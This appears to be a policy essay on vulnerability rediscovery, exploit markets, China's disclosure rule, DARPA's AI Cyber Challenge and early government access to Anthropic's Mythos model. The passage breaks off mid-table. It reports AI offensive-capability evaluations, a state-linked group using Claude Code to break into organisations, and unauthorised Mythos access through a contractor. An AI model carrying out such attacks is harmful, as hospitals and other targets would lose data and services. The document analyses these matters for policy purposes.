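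One reason for the difference is that the studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, while Herr and colleagues' records include many that a spy might never use. Bug bounties also draw many people to the same products, where they are likely to find the same easy mistakes. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next most severe category.

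Each method also misses some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could count a flaw only once it became public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects, this misses the rivals an agency worries about most, those who find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues could seldom count people who found a flaw after it was patched, because by then there was little reason to report it. The records they used were also incomplete. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

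Herr and colleagues had to correct their first version because Google's automatic testing system had produced many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome. They checked the records by hand and lowered the duplicate rate. The original abstract had also suggested that rediscovered US government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) withdrew this claim because nobody outside the agencies knows what kinds of flaws they keep.

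The Shadow Brokers leak provides a small, direct sample of the flaws that agencies keep secret. According to Herr and colleagues, somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leaked NSA files. That is 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to give a reliable rate.

### A flaw kept for five years

A low annual rate can become a high risk over time. If r is the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year, the chance that they find it within t years is

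1 − (1 − r)^t

At Ablon and Bogart's 5.76 percent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9424^5, or about 26 percent.

| Annual rate | Taken from | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart's median | 26% |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 44% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 49% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 71% |

The formula assumes the risk stays the same each year. This is doubtful for Herr and colleagues' figures, because the researchers measured second reports in the period before a patch, often only weeks or months. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries they recorded came within about a month. If easy flaws are found again quickly and hard ones never are, the five-year figures are too high. They could also be too low, because an unpatched flaw stays available for others to find.

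Ablon and Bogart's own data doesn't fit the 26 percent either. They followed 127 of the exploits, and outsiders found and published half of the flaws within 5.07 years. That result is consistent with a steady rate of about 12.8 percent a year, which is almost the same as Herr and colleagues' overall figure. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

For exploits like BUSBY's, the true rate of discovery probably lies between the two RAND figures, neither of which is quite right for an agency's stock. The median of 5.76 percent gives little weight to years when many flaws became public. The group of 127 makes discovery look more common than it was, because it leaves out flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code and flaws in products that nobody maintained any longer.

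Theft adds to the risk that an agency will lose exclusive control of an exploit. A hypothetical 5 percent annual chance of theft would raise the five-year risk from 26 to 42 percent.

The decision also depends on how much damage would follow. Imagine a flaw that brings in intelligence worth $5 million a year and would do $100 million of damage in hostile hands. Suppose half of the people who might find it are hostile and the rest would report it. At 5.76 percent, the expected damage is

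0.0576 × 0.5 × $100 million = $2.9 million a year

and the agency should keep the flaw. At 12.7 percent the damage comes to $6.4 million, and the agency should report it. So the gap between the studies' main results is large enough to reverse the decision. If the flaw could cause another NotPetya, with $10 billion of damage, the lower rate alone would give an expected loss of $288 million a year, and very little intelligence is worth that much.

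These calculations make reporting look somewhat better than it is, because they assume that a report prevents all the damage, even on computers that nobody patches. But the agency can keep some flaws and report others. Ablon and Bogart suggest that because exploits last so long, an agency may need only a few for each product and could report similar flaws that it doesn't need.

### If AI makes rediscovery more common

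Both studies used data from before AI models could search for flaws on their own. There are good reasons to expect r to rise. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws could have a high overlap if many researchers used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues similarly noted that once a fuzzer is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it too. Both points apply to an AI model that anyone can rent.

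If r, the yearly chance that somebody else finds a kept flaw, rose to 50 percent, the chance of this happening within five years would be 97 percent. The chance reaches one half after about five years when r is 12.7 percent, after one year when r is 50 percent, and after about five months when r is 80 percent. The two higher rates are examples, not measurements.

The overlap between AI searches in 2026 supports the same conclusion, but it comes from flaws that people reported, and it seems to be much lower for the hardest ones. The flaws that an intelligence agency keeps secret may be more like the hardest ones, especially if they depend on unusual mathematics. An agency could test this by searching the same software with models that outsiders can use and counting how many of its secret flaws the models find.

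It also matters who finds the flaw, because any discovery makes the secret less valuable to the NSA, but only a criminal's makes secrecy more harmful to the hospitals. If the volunteer's AI finds the flaw in the scanning library, the hospitals get a patch and the NSA loses its way into the ministry. If a criminal's AI finds it, the hospitals may lose their patient records while the NSA still believes that it alone knows about the flaw.

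AI might also reduce what an agency loses by reporting a flaw, since the same models could help it find a replacement. But an agency that expects a flaw to stay secret for only months might use it sooner and more often instead of reporting it.

Maintainers' overload seems a weak reason for the government to withhold flaws from them. A few dozen more reports a year would hardly add to the thousands already waiting, and a flaw that the NSA is already exploiting is certainly real.

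The VEP's annual review would be too slow if rediscovery became that common. At 50 percent a year, other people would have found half of the kept flaws before the board reviewed them again. By 2026 some people were proposing to replace the process. A smaller change would be to review each kept flaw whenever a much better model came out, because the chance of someone else finding it would probably jump then.

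## Who received earlier flaws and hacking tools first

The claim that attackers have historically gained new ways of finding flaws before defenders rests mostly on cases in which governments bought flaws, used the law to demand them, or kept them secret. Spies or police knew about these flaws while users were still exposed to them. But researchers have also published powerful tools for finding flaws that anyone can use, and the US military funded some of them.

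### Selling flaws to governments

Software makers pay bounties so they can fix flaws, while a broker's customers want the flaws left unfixed. Vupen, a French company, sold exploits to governments, and its founder started the broker Zerodium in 2015.

Brokers advertise higher prices for flaws than the products' makers do. Zerodium's top price was about $2.5 million, according to ForkLog, and its Dubai rival Crowdfense has since offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $5 million for a way into an Android phone. Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025. Bonuses could take the total above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025).

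The real gap may be smaller, because these figures are advertised offers, not sale prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a set of working notes, estimates that brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. At that rate, an exploit advertised at $7 million would sell for $2.1 million to $4.9 million, which is close to what Apple now offers. But most bounties are far smaller. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each.

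Building an exploit for a widely used product takes 6 to 18 months of full-time work, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Few skilled people would do that for $44,000, though most of the flaws Apple pays for probably took much less work.

Researchers who sell to governments may not get the full price either. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that someone who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000 that could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. Middlemen add to the price because few hackers know anyone in government who buys exploits. Some middlemen sell to other middlemen, so the researcher may never learn who used the flaw or how many buyers there were.

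Google attributed about half of the zero-days it found attackers using in 2023 and 2024 to companies that sell to governments. This is good evidence that governments often buy access to flaws before product makers know about them, although Google could count only detected attacks.

Prices are also high partly because defences have improved. In the early 2000s, an exploit took days or weeks to develop. Phones and browsers now have so many layers of protection that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. A government may still get such an exploit first, but it pays more than most criminals could recover in ransom from a hospital.

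### The Trenchant case

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Lawfare. Over three years from 2022, Williams stole eight exploit components that Trenchant was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

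In February 2026 a US judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker, CyberScoop reported.

The broker agreed to pay up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, including further payments for technical support. Williams reportedly received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. Trenchant lost $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component. Russia's government could therefore have gained access to American exploits for a small fraction of their value to the company that made them.

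Two sets of government customers could get the exploits, while the seller gave the makers of the targeted software no warning. The case therefore supports the claim that attackers get such tools first. It also shows that a government has little control over an exploit that a contractor's employees can copy. The Department of Justice did not name the exploits, so outsiders can't tell how long the flaws stayed open or who was attacked.

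### China's 2021 reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of hardware and software to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, as Duan and Xie explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). It only encourages others who find flaws to report them to the government. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and may not send unpublished details abroad except to the maker. The authorities can fine a maker up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) if it refuses to comply or if its failure to comply has serious consequences.

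Some later descriptions make the rule sound stricter. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report from the security company Recorded Future, describes a ban on disclosure to foreign entities without mentioning the exception for product makers. If Duan and Xie are right, a researcher in China can still report an iPhone flaw to Apple.

Under the rule, the Chinese state learns of a flaw before the software's users do, though not before its maker. Suppose the company that sells the patient-records system also did business in China. It would have to report the scanning flaw within two days of learning about it. If it released a fix 90 days after learning about the flaw, Chinese officials could know about it for 88 days while the 200 hospitals had no fix to install. The European Union also requires companies to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already using.

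The reports can reach China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), an intelligence agency that spies abroad. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the industry ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency team, which shares flaws with partner organisations. The partners include the Beijing office of an MSS bureau and a military contractor linked to the theft of data from Anthem, an American health insurer.

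The MSS also receives flaws independently of the 2021 rule. It runs its own database, and 151 security companies provide it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

It is harder to show that the MSS uses what companies report. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) studied 300 flaws and concluded that the MSS was probably assessing the most dangerous ones for use in its own operations before its database published them. This is evidence of the agency's habits, but it predates the rule by four years. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, states without qualification that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government.

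Counts of Chinese attacks don't show whether the new rule is feeding them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and thought the rule was probably the reason. Cary and Del Rosso caution that this was based on less than a year of data. Recorded Future then counted 12 zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023, 5 in 2024, and 10 of the 104 found worldwide in 2025 up to the time of its report. It suggested that China might be saving its best flaws for a crisis. But if a rise is evidence that the rule is feeding attacks and a fall is evidence that China is stockpiling, no count could be evidence against the theory. Recorded Future acknowledges that the fall may only reflect how few attacks anyone detects and traces to China.

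The rule may also have disrupted China's older systems. The emergency team published fewer flaws in its public database after the rule took effect, and almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial equipment in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for patches. Overall, the evidence shows that the MSS has access to the reports and a strong motive to use them, but it doesn't show which attacks, if any, began with a company's report.

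Companies have reason to take the reporting system seriously. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and told the foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) points out that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear. The ministry may have relied on the new rule or on a clause in Alibaba's contract.

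### How institutions direct people and research

A flaw found at a hacking contest may be fixed or exploited, depending on who receives it. Pwn2Own's organisers pass flaws to the products' makers, who can then fix them. Chinese hackers stopped taking part after their government barred them from travelling to foreign contests. China's own version, the Tianfu Cup, began in 2018. Its organisers send the flaws to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, and DeSombre Bernsen describes how the police used flaws from the contest against Uyghurs and other minorities. If the Chinese government had let its hackers compete abroad, their findings might have made everyone's phones safer.

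The Chinese military has also taken an interest in tools that find flaws automatically. In 2017, a year after the US military's research agency DARPA held a contest for such tools, China launched its own series, the Robot Hacking Games. A military university won the first contest. According to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, the military was managing contests itself in 2019. That put it in an ideal position to spot the best tools and hire the people who built them.

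A general method can be kept secret from civilians for much longer than a single flaw can. In 1974 IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and used it to strengthen the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret. Academic researchers learned of it about 16 years later, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. The IBM designer Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. This is probably the clearest case of an intelligence agency having a general tool first, though it concerned ciphers rather than mistakes in software. Ordinary users still benefited somewhat, because the cipher they relied on was stronger.

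### American and Chinese supplies of zero-days

DeSombre Bernsen compared how the two governments get zero-days, using data on hacking contests and interviews with about 30 people, including exploit sellers and current and former officials.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Defence contractors, which often buy from small firms and foreign researchers | Large technology and security companies, start-ups and contests |
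| What buyers value most | Reliability and a low risk of detection | Getting access quickly, even at a higher risk of detection |
| After others discover the flaw | Agencies are more likely to abandon the exploit | More hacking groups get to use it |
| Role of big technology companies | They fix flaws, and some sue foreign exploit sellers | They help to supply the state with flaws |
| Entrants in government-backed contests | About 2,000 in the main contest | Over 11,000 on average in each of the top ten |

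The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, an email server, show how the Chinese system can use one flaw several times. A Chinese group began exploiting the flaw two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft on 5 January. Several other Chinese groups were using it before the patch came out on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that elite teams get new flaws before weaker teams do. It isn't clear whether the first group found the flaw independently or obtained the researcher's work. The attacks came before the 2021 reporting rule, so the rule can't explain them.

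The American half of the comparison is more reliable than the Chinese half. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls the American half excellent but points out that the Chinese half describes what Americans think about China, because Chinese experts would be hard to interview. Many of the interviewees were anonymous, and DeSombre Bernsen discloses that many were past or present colleagues and that one was her husband, who ran a DARPA programme to automate building exploits.

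Neither the United States nor China directs all of its cybersecurity work to its intelligence agencies. The NSA recognises 461 academic centres for cybersecurity but certifies only 21 of them to train students in cyber operations. American officials have spent far more on encouraging companies to use AI for defence than for attack, although intelligence agencies do their own AI research in secret. Chinese researchers accounted for 27 percent of the flaws reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023. An automated tool from the Chinese company Huawei has been a leading contributor of fixes to the Linux kernel since 2021.

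A government that gets a flaw first may not be the only one that has it. Before the NSA's hacking tools leaked, a Chinese group was already using a flaw connected with them. The group had either found the flaw independently or caught the NSA using it and copied the method. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be certain that an exploit is theirs alone.

### Tools that defenders got early

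Fuzzing has been public for most of its history. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a study in which random input crashed a quarter to a third of the standard programs they tested on each version of Unix. They gave away their tools. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which is free for open-source projects, so volunteer maintainers could get the results of large-scale fuzzing without paying for computers. Attackers could also use the published fuzzers, but maintainers didn't get them any later.

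Other organisations compete with spies and criminals for individual flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, has bought flaws from independent researchers since 2005 and reported them to the makers of the affected products. This lets researchers earn money without selling to a government. Its owner, now Trend Micro, can protect its own customers before the patch comes out, so some defenders are still protected earlier than others.

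Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reports, and it also investigates zero-days that attackers are already using. DeSombre Bernsen notes that in 2020 and 2021 its work ended several Western counter-terrorism operations that had relied on flaws in Android and Chrome. Intelligence agencies had known about those flaws before Google did. Critics objected that Google had helped terrorists, but its work also made other Android and Chrome users safer.

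### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Military money also funds defence. In DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the 2025 final, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43.

The first published shares, 77 percent found and 61 percent patched, assumed 70 planted flaws, as Axios reported. The organisers later found that there had been only 63, according to a correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The right shares are therefore

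54 / 63 ≈ 86% found, and 43 / 63 ≈ 68% patched

In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. In the final, the average task cost about $152 and the average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. These totals combine all seven teams' results, so a defender running only one system should expect to find less.

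Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the results, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven are available. By March 2026 the teams had used them to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid $830,000 of the $1.4 million it had set aside for this work.

Hospitals and utilities have been slow to use the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success with the US health department, and the two search medical devices for flaws together. The hospitals that most need a free tool may be the last to use it, but they still benefit if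 someone else runs it on the software they buy.

Both attackers and defenders can download the systems built for DARPA's contest. Everyone got access at about the same time, except the teams that built the systems, which could use them on real software earlier. The contest doesn't show what would happen if defenders had a tool for months while attackers had nothing similar.

### Why sharing a tool is different from sharing a flaw

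A flaw loses its value to a spy agency as the targets install the patch, so brokers, their customers and the police behind the Tianfu Cup have a reason to keep makers from learning about it.

A general search tool still works after defenders get a copy, so an agency can share one with them and keep using it. A fuzzer that found a mistake in last year's scanning library can search this year's version, and any number of people can run it at once.

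But an agency may lose a lot by sharing the tool. Suppose the tool can find 100 flaws in the programs the agency's targets use, and the agency is exploiting five of them. If it reports one of the five, it still has four, and the tool can find others. If it publishes the tool and makers fix 70 of the 100 flaws at random, the agency will lose three or four of its five on average, along with most of the replacements. The tool will still find flaws in other programs and new code. So the distinction weakens the case for keeping general tools secret but doesn't remove it, especially if makers would run the tool and fix what it found.

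Sharing a tool can also both help and harm defenders more than sharing a flaw. A report of one flaw helps the program's maker fix it, and perhaps a few similar ones. A tool can find flaws that nobody yet knows about, including those that would otherwise have reached a broker. But if criminals also get the tool, they can look for flaws in programs whose makers never run it.

The Chinese and American contests for automated tools fit this distinction fairly well. Both militaries could learn from the results, and DARPA could publish seven complete systems without losing its ability to build more. The secrecy about differential cryptanalysis fits less well. IBM and the NSA shared the benefit of the method by strengthening one cipher, but kept the method secret because it could still be used against other ciphers.

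### Why the known cases give no rate

Counting the known cases would not show how often attackers come first, because people who attack with a secret tool want nobody to know about it. The public learns about such tools mainly through a leak, a prosecution or an insider who speaks up decades later, whereas people who release a tool for defenders want it widely known.

Nobody knows what share of agencies' secret tools becomes public, so the known cases can't show how many tools agencies had before anyone else. Suppose the public knows of two. If 1 in 20 such tools becomes known, there were probably about 40. If half become known, there were about four.

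Cases in which defenders had a tool first may also be missing from the record. A large software company may search its own products for years with a tool it has not published, and few people would hear about the flaws it removed before release. A public launch does not prove that civilians were first, because an intelligence agency could have been fuzzing programs before 1990 without leaving any public record.

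Secret tools are probably even harder to detect than secret flaws. An investigator who examines a hacked computer may recover the exploit and work out which flaw it used, but can seldom tell how the attacker found the flaw. A skilled person reading the code, a fuzzer or an AI model could each have found it. The known cases suggest that attackers often get individual flaws first and that general tools are more often public from the start. But part of that difference may exist only because secret tools leave so little evidence.

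## Who received AI vulnerability tools first in 2025 and 2026

The public learned unusually quickly that an intelligence agency had Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and twelve days later journalists reported that the NSA was using it. Most later news about government use also came from anonymous officials, who said much more about which agencies had the model than about how those agencies used it.

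### What Mythos could do

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran an early evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview using exercises in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

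The institute had also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A long attack demands high reliability at every step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would have to succeed at about 96 percent of the steps it tried:

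0.963^32 ≈ 0.30

With a 98.4 percent chance of success at each step, it would finish 6 times in 10. A newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the improvement, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, which no model had finished before.

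These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders and no security software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say how well it would do against good defences.

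The attacks were not especially cheap either. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Mythos, so an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, though the true cost was probably lower because some attempts would have stopped early. An expert paid $200 an hour would charge $4,000 for 20 hours. The model's main advantage over the expert was that a customer could run many copies at once.

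Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating, objecting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. In June, more than 100 experts and company leaders wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The newer Mythos had beaten GPT-5.5 in the British tests in May, though. But if the sceptics were even roughly right, access to Mythos put an organisation only a month or two ahead of everyone else.

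### Whom Anthropic let in

Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing, counting itself. The others were the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and five technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, most of which it did not name. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, Mythos, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks.

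All twelve are based in the United States, and none is an individual researcher. Anthropic presented the work partly as a way to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, which made Chinese and Russian companies very unlikely partners, although the announcement did not explicitly exclude them. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, so the volunteer who wrote the scanning library had some chance of getting it. Independent researchers had no such way to apply at launch.

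Hospitals had to wait longer. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would affect far fewer, and even an attack on a company that sells software to 200 hospitals might not affect that many.

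The US government may have slowed this expansion. NCT, a small news site citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the Trump administration had opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120, partly because wider access would make misuse or a leak more likely. Anthropic then added more organisations than the plan had proposed, after what it described as weeks of work with partners and the government. If the report is right, officials opposed wider access for civilian defenders while the government's own signals intelligence agency had the model.

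Anthropic released a limited version, Fable 5, to ordinary customers in early June. It is related to the newer Mythos 5 but has safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a programme with several levels of access.

### The NSA gets the model and CISA does not

Axios reported on 19 April 2026, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos. One source said the agency was among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. Neither explained what the agency was doing with it. The NSA was an unlikely customer because it is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier that year. The department had previously used that label for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous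 weapons.

Two days later, Axios reported that CISA, the civilian agency that advises banks and power plants, had no access to the model, again citing two anonymous sources. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency could not run it to look for flaws itself.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations", with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations or only adapted the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA tested its own systems first, then Microsoft's, before exploring offensive uses. If so, even the NSA started with defence, though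 its tests of Microsoft's systems could have served either purpose, because the agency could report a flaw it found or ask the VEP's board for permission to keep it secret.

The offensive work seems to have continued through the summer. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported tests of whether Mythos could help break into highly protected foreign networks. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times story, lists the countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Based on these accounts, the NSA probably explored using Mythos for attack. None of them describes a successful break-in, and some may rely on the same officials.

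Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and gave the NSA's director as his source. An official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives another account, that Warner had misunderstood the director. A US official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said the agency's own testers had been checking the security of internal networks.

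Officials have an obvious reason to play down a weakness in classified systems, and the NSA declined to comment. But the correction is more believable than the original remark, which was second-hand and very brief. It also fits the British tests, where Mythos failed to finish a long attack in most of its attempts. Both versions describe a defensive exercise, in which the government looked for holes in its own networks.

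CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, two months after the launch. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* attributes this to two anonymous sources, one of them a US official. Within days, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by switching both models off for all customers. Some NSA analysts then learned that they were losing Mythos 5, though the agency may still have had access to earlier versions. For a short time, CISA had Mythos Preview while parts of the NSA had lost the newer Mythos 5.

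Fable came back around the start of July. On 6 July, Satter reported for Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to scan the government's code. Two of his three anonymous sources said the scans had already found many flaws, but Reuters could not establish how serious they were.

### Why CISA waited

One explanation is that the US government put intelligence agencies first. In mid-April an administration official told Axios that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic", though the official was referring to the company's products in general (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, wrote in an email that officials were working with the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model" to other agencies (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB’s examination of Mythos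 is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). So intelligence agencies had a say in when civilian agencies would get the model. But no known document or witness shows that anyone decided the NSA should have it before CISA.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic can't by itself explain the difference between the NSA and CISA. The ban on Pentagon contracts applied to the NSA's parent department but not to CISA's. President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and civilian officials may have been more reluctant than the NSA to ignore him, though this is a guess.

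CISA had also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. An industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game". These problems might well have made CISA slow to ask for a new tool and slow to get an answer. But it still had people who could use such a tool, and they were scanning government code within about a month of getting Mythos.

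A lack of decisions from the White House fits the evidence better, because it would explain why so many civilian agencies were waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) describes anger at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cyber policy. One person said the office had largely kept agencies from making their own decisions about AI models and that many technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked". Another said it had lobbied for wider access in some cases. Lawfare questions whether the office was in charge of the response to Mythos. CISA eventually got the model while it still lacked White House instructions on how to use it, so access evidently required only approval, not written rules. CISA's loss of staff and influence probably delayed that approval.

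The delay mattered less for hospitals, because CISA does not write their software and Microsoft, which writes much of it, had Mythos by April. It mattered more for the government's own code, which nobody at CISA could scan with Mythos until June, and for companies that rely on CISA to tell them which dangers to deal with first.

### What attackers had

Attackers began using AI without access to Mythos. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude Code was on sale to the public, so the attackers had no earlier access to it than defenders such as hospitals did, but few defenders were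 prepared for this use of it.

Other governments' hackers were also using AI. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that companies' reports from the previous six months showed attackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using it in cyber operations. Sutton was arguing that American forces should adopt AI faster, and the testimony doesn't separate finding new flaws from simpler uses such as writing phishing messages. Google provided more direct evidence of AI finding new flaws in May 2026, when it reported a zero-day that criminals had found with AI. So within two months of Glasswing's launch, at least one criminal group had an AI tool good enough to find an unknown flaw.

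A few people also got into Mythos without permission, through a contractor. As in the Trenchant case, the weak point was a company with legitimate access. A copied exploit can't be recovered, but most Glasswing participants use Mythos over the internet, on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so Anthropic can close an account once it knows about the misuse. The intruder would still know about any flaws they had already found.

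By November 2026, people with no training could find some flaws using free models. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter who doesn't write code, describes finding one in six hours with two of these models. One model suggested looking at add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, because they are widely used but get less scrutiny than software like Linux. Otto found the flaw in WPIDE, an add-on installed on more than 40,000 sites. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. Otto reported it to a security company, which confirmed it within a day, and it received a CVE number.

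This is one success, and people seldom publish articles about six-hour searches that find nothing. The flaw was of a well-known type, and exploiting it required tricking an administrator. It is much like the easy web software flaws that cheap models rediscovered in Simecek and colleagues' test. WPIDE's developers could have used the same free models, but they would have had to think of doing so before anyone else did.

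The free models available to attackers will also keep improving. In June, Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind the leading ones, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a person, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its previous estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that pace, a model six months behind the leader could handle tasks about 40 percent as long, and a model a year behind, about 17 percent. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a single jump. A criminal with last year's model would miss many of the hardest flaws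 but could still find plenty to use against a hospital that patches slowly.

### Whether offence came first

The dates for Mythos give a mixed answer to the claim that attackers get new tools before civilian defenders.

| Who | Earliest known access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many of Glasswing's partners | Several weeks before 7 April | Announcement by Anthropic |
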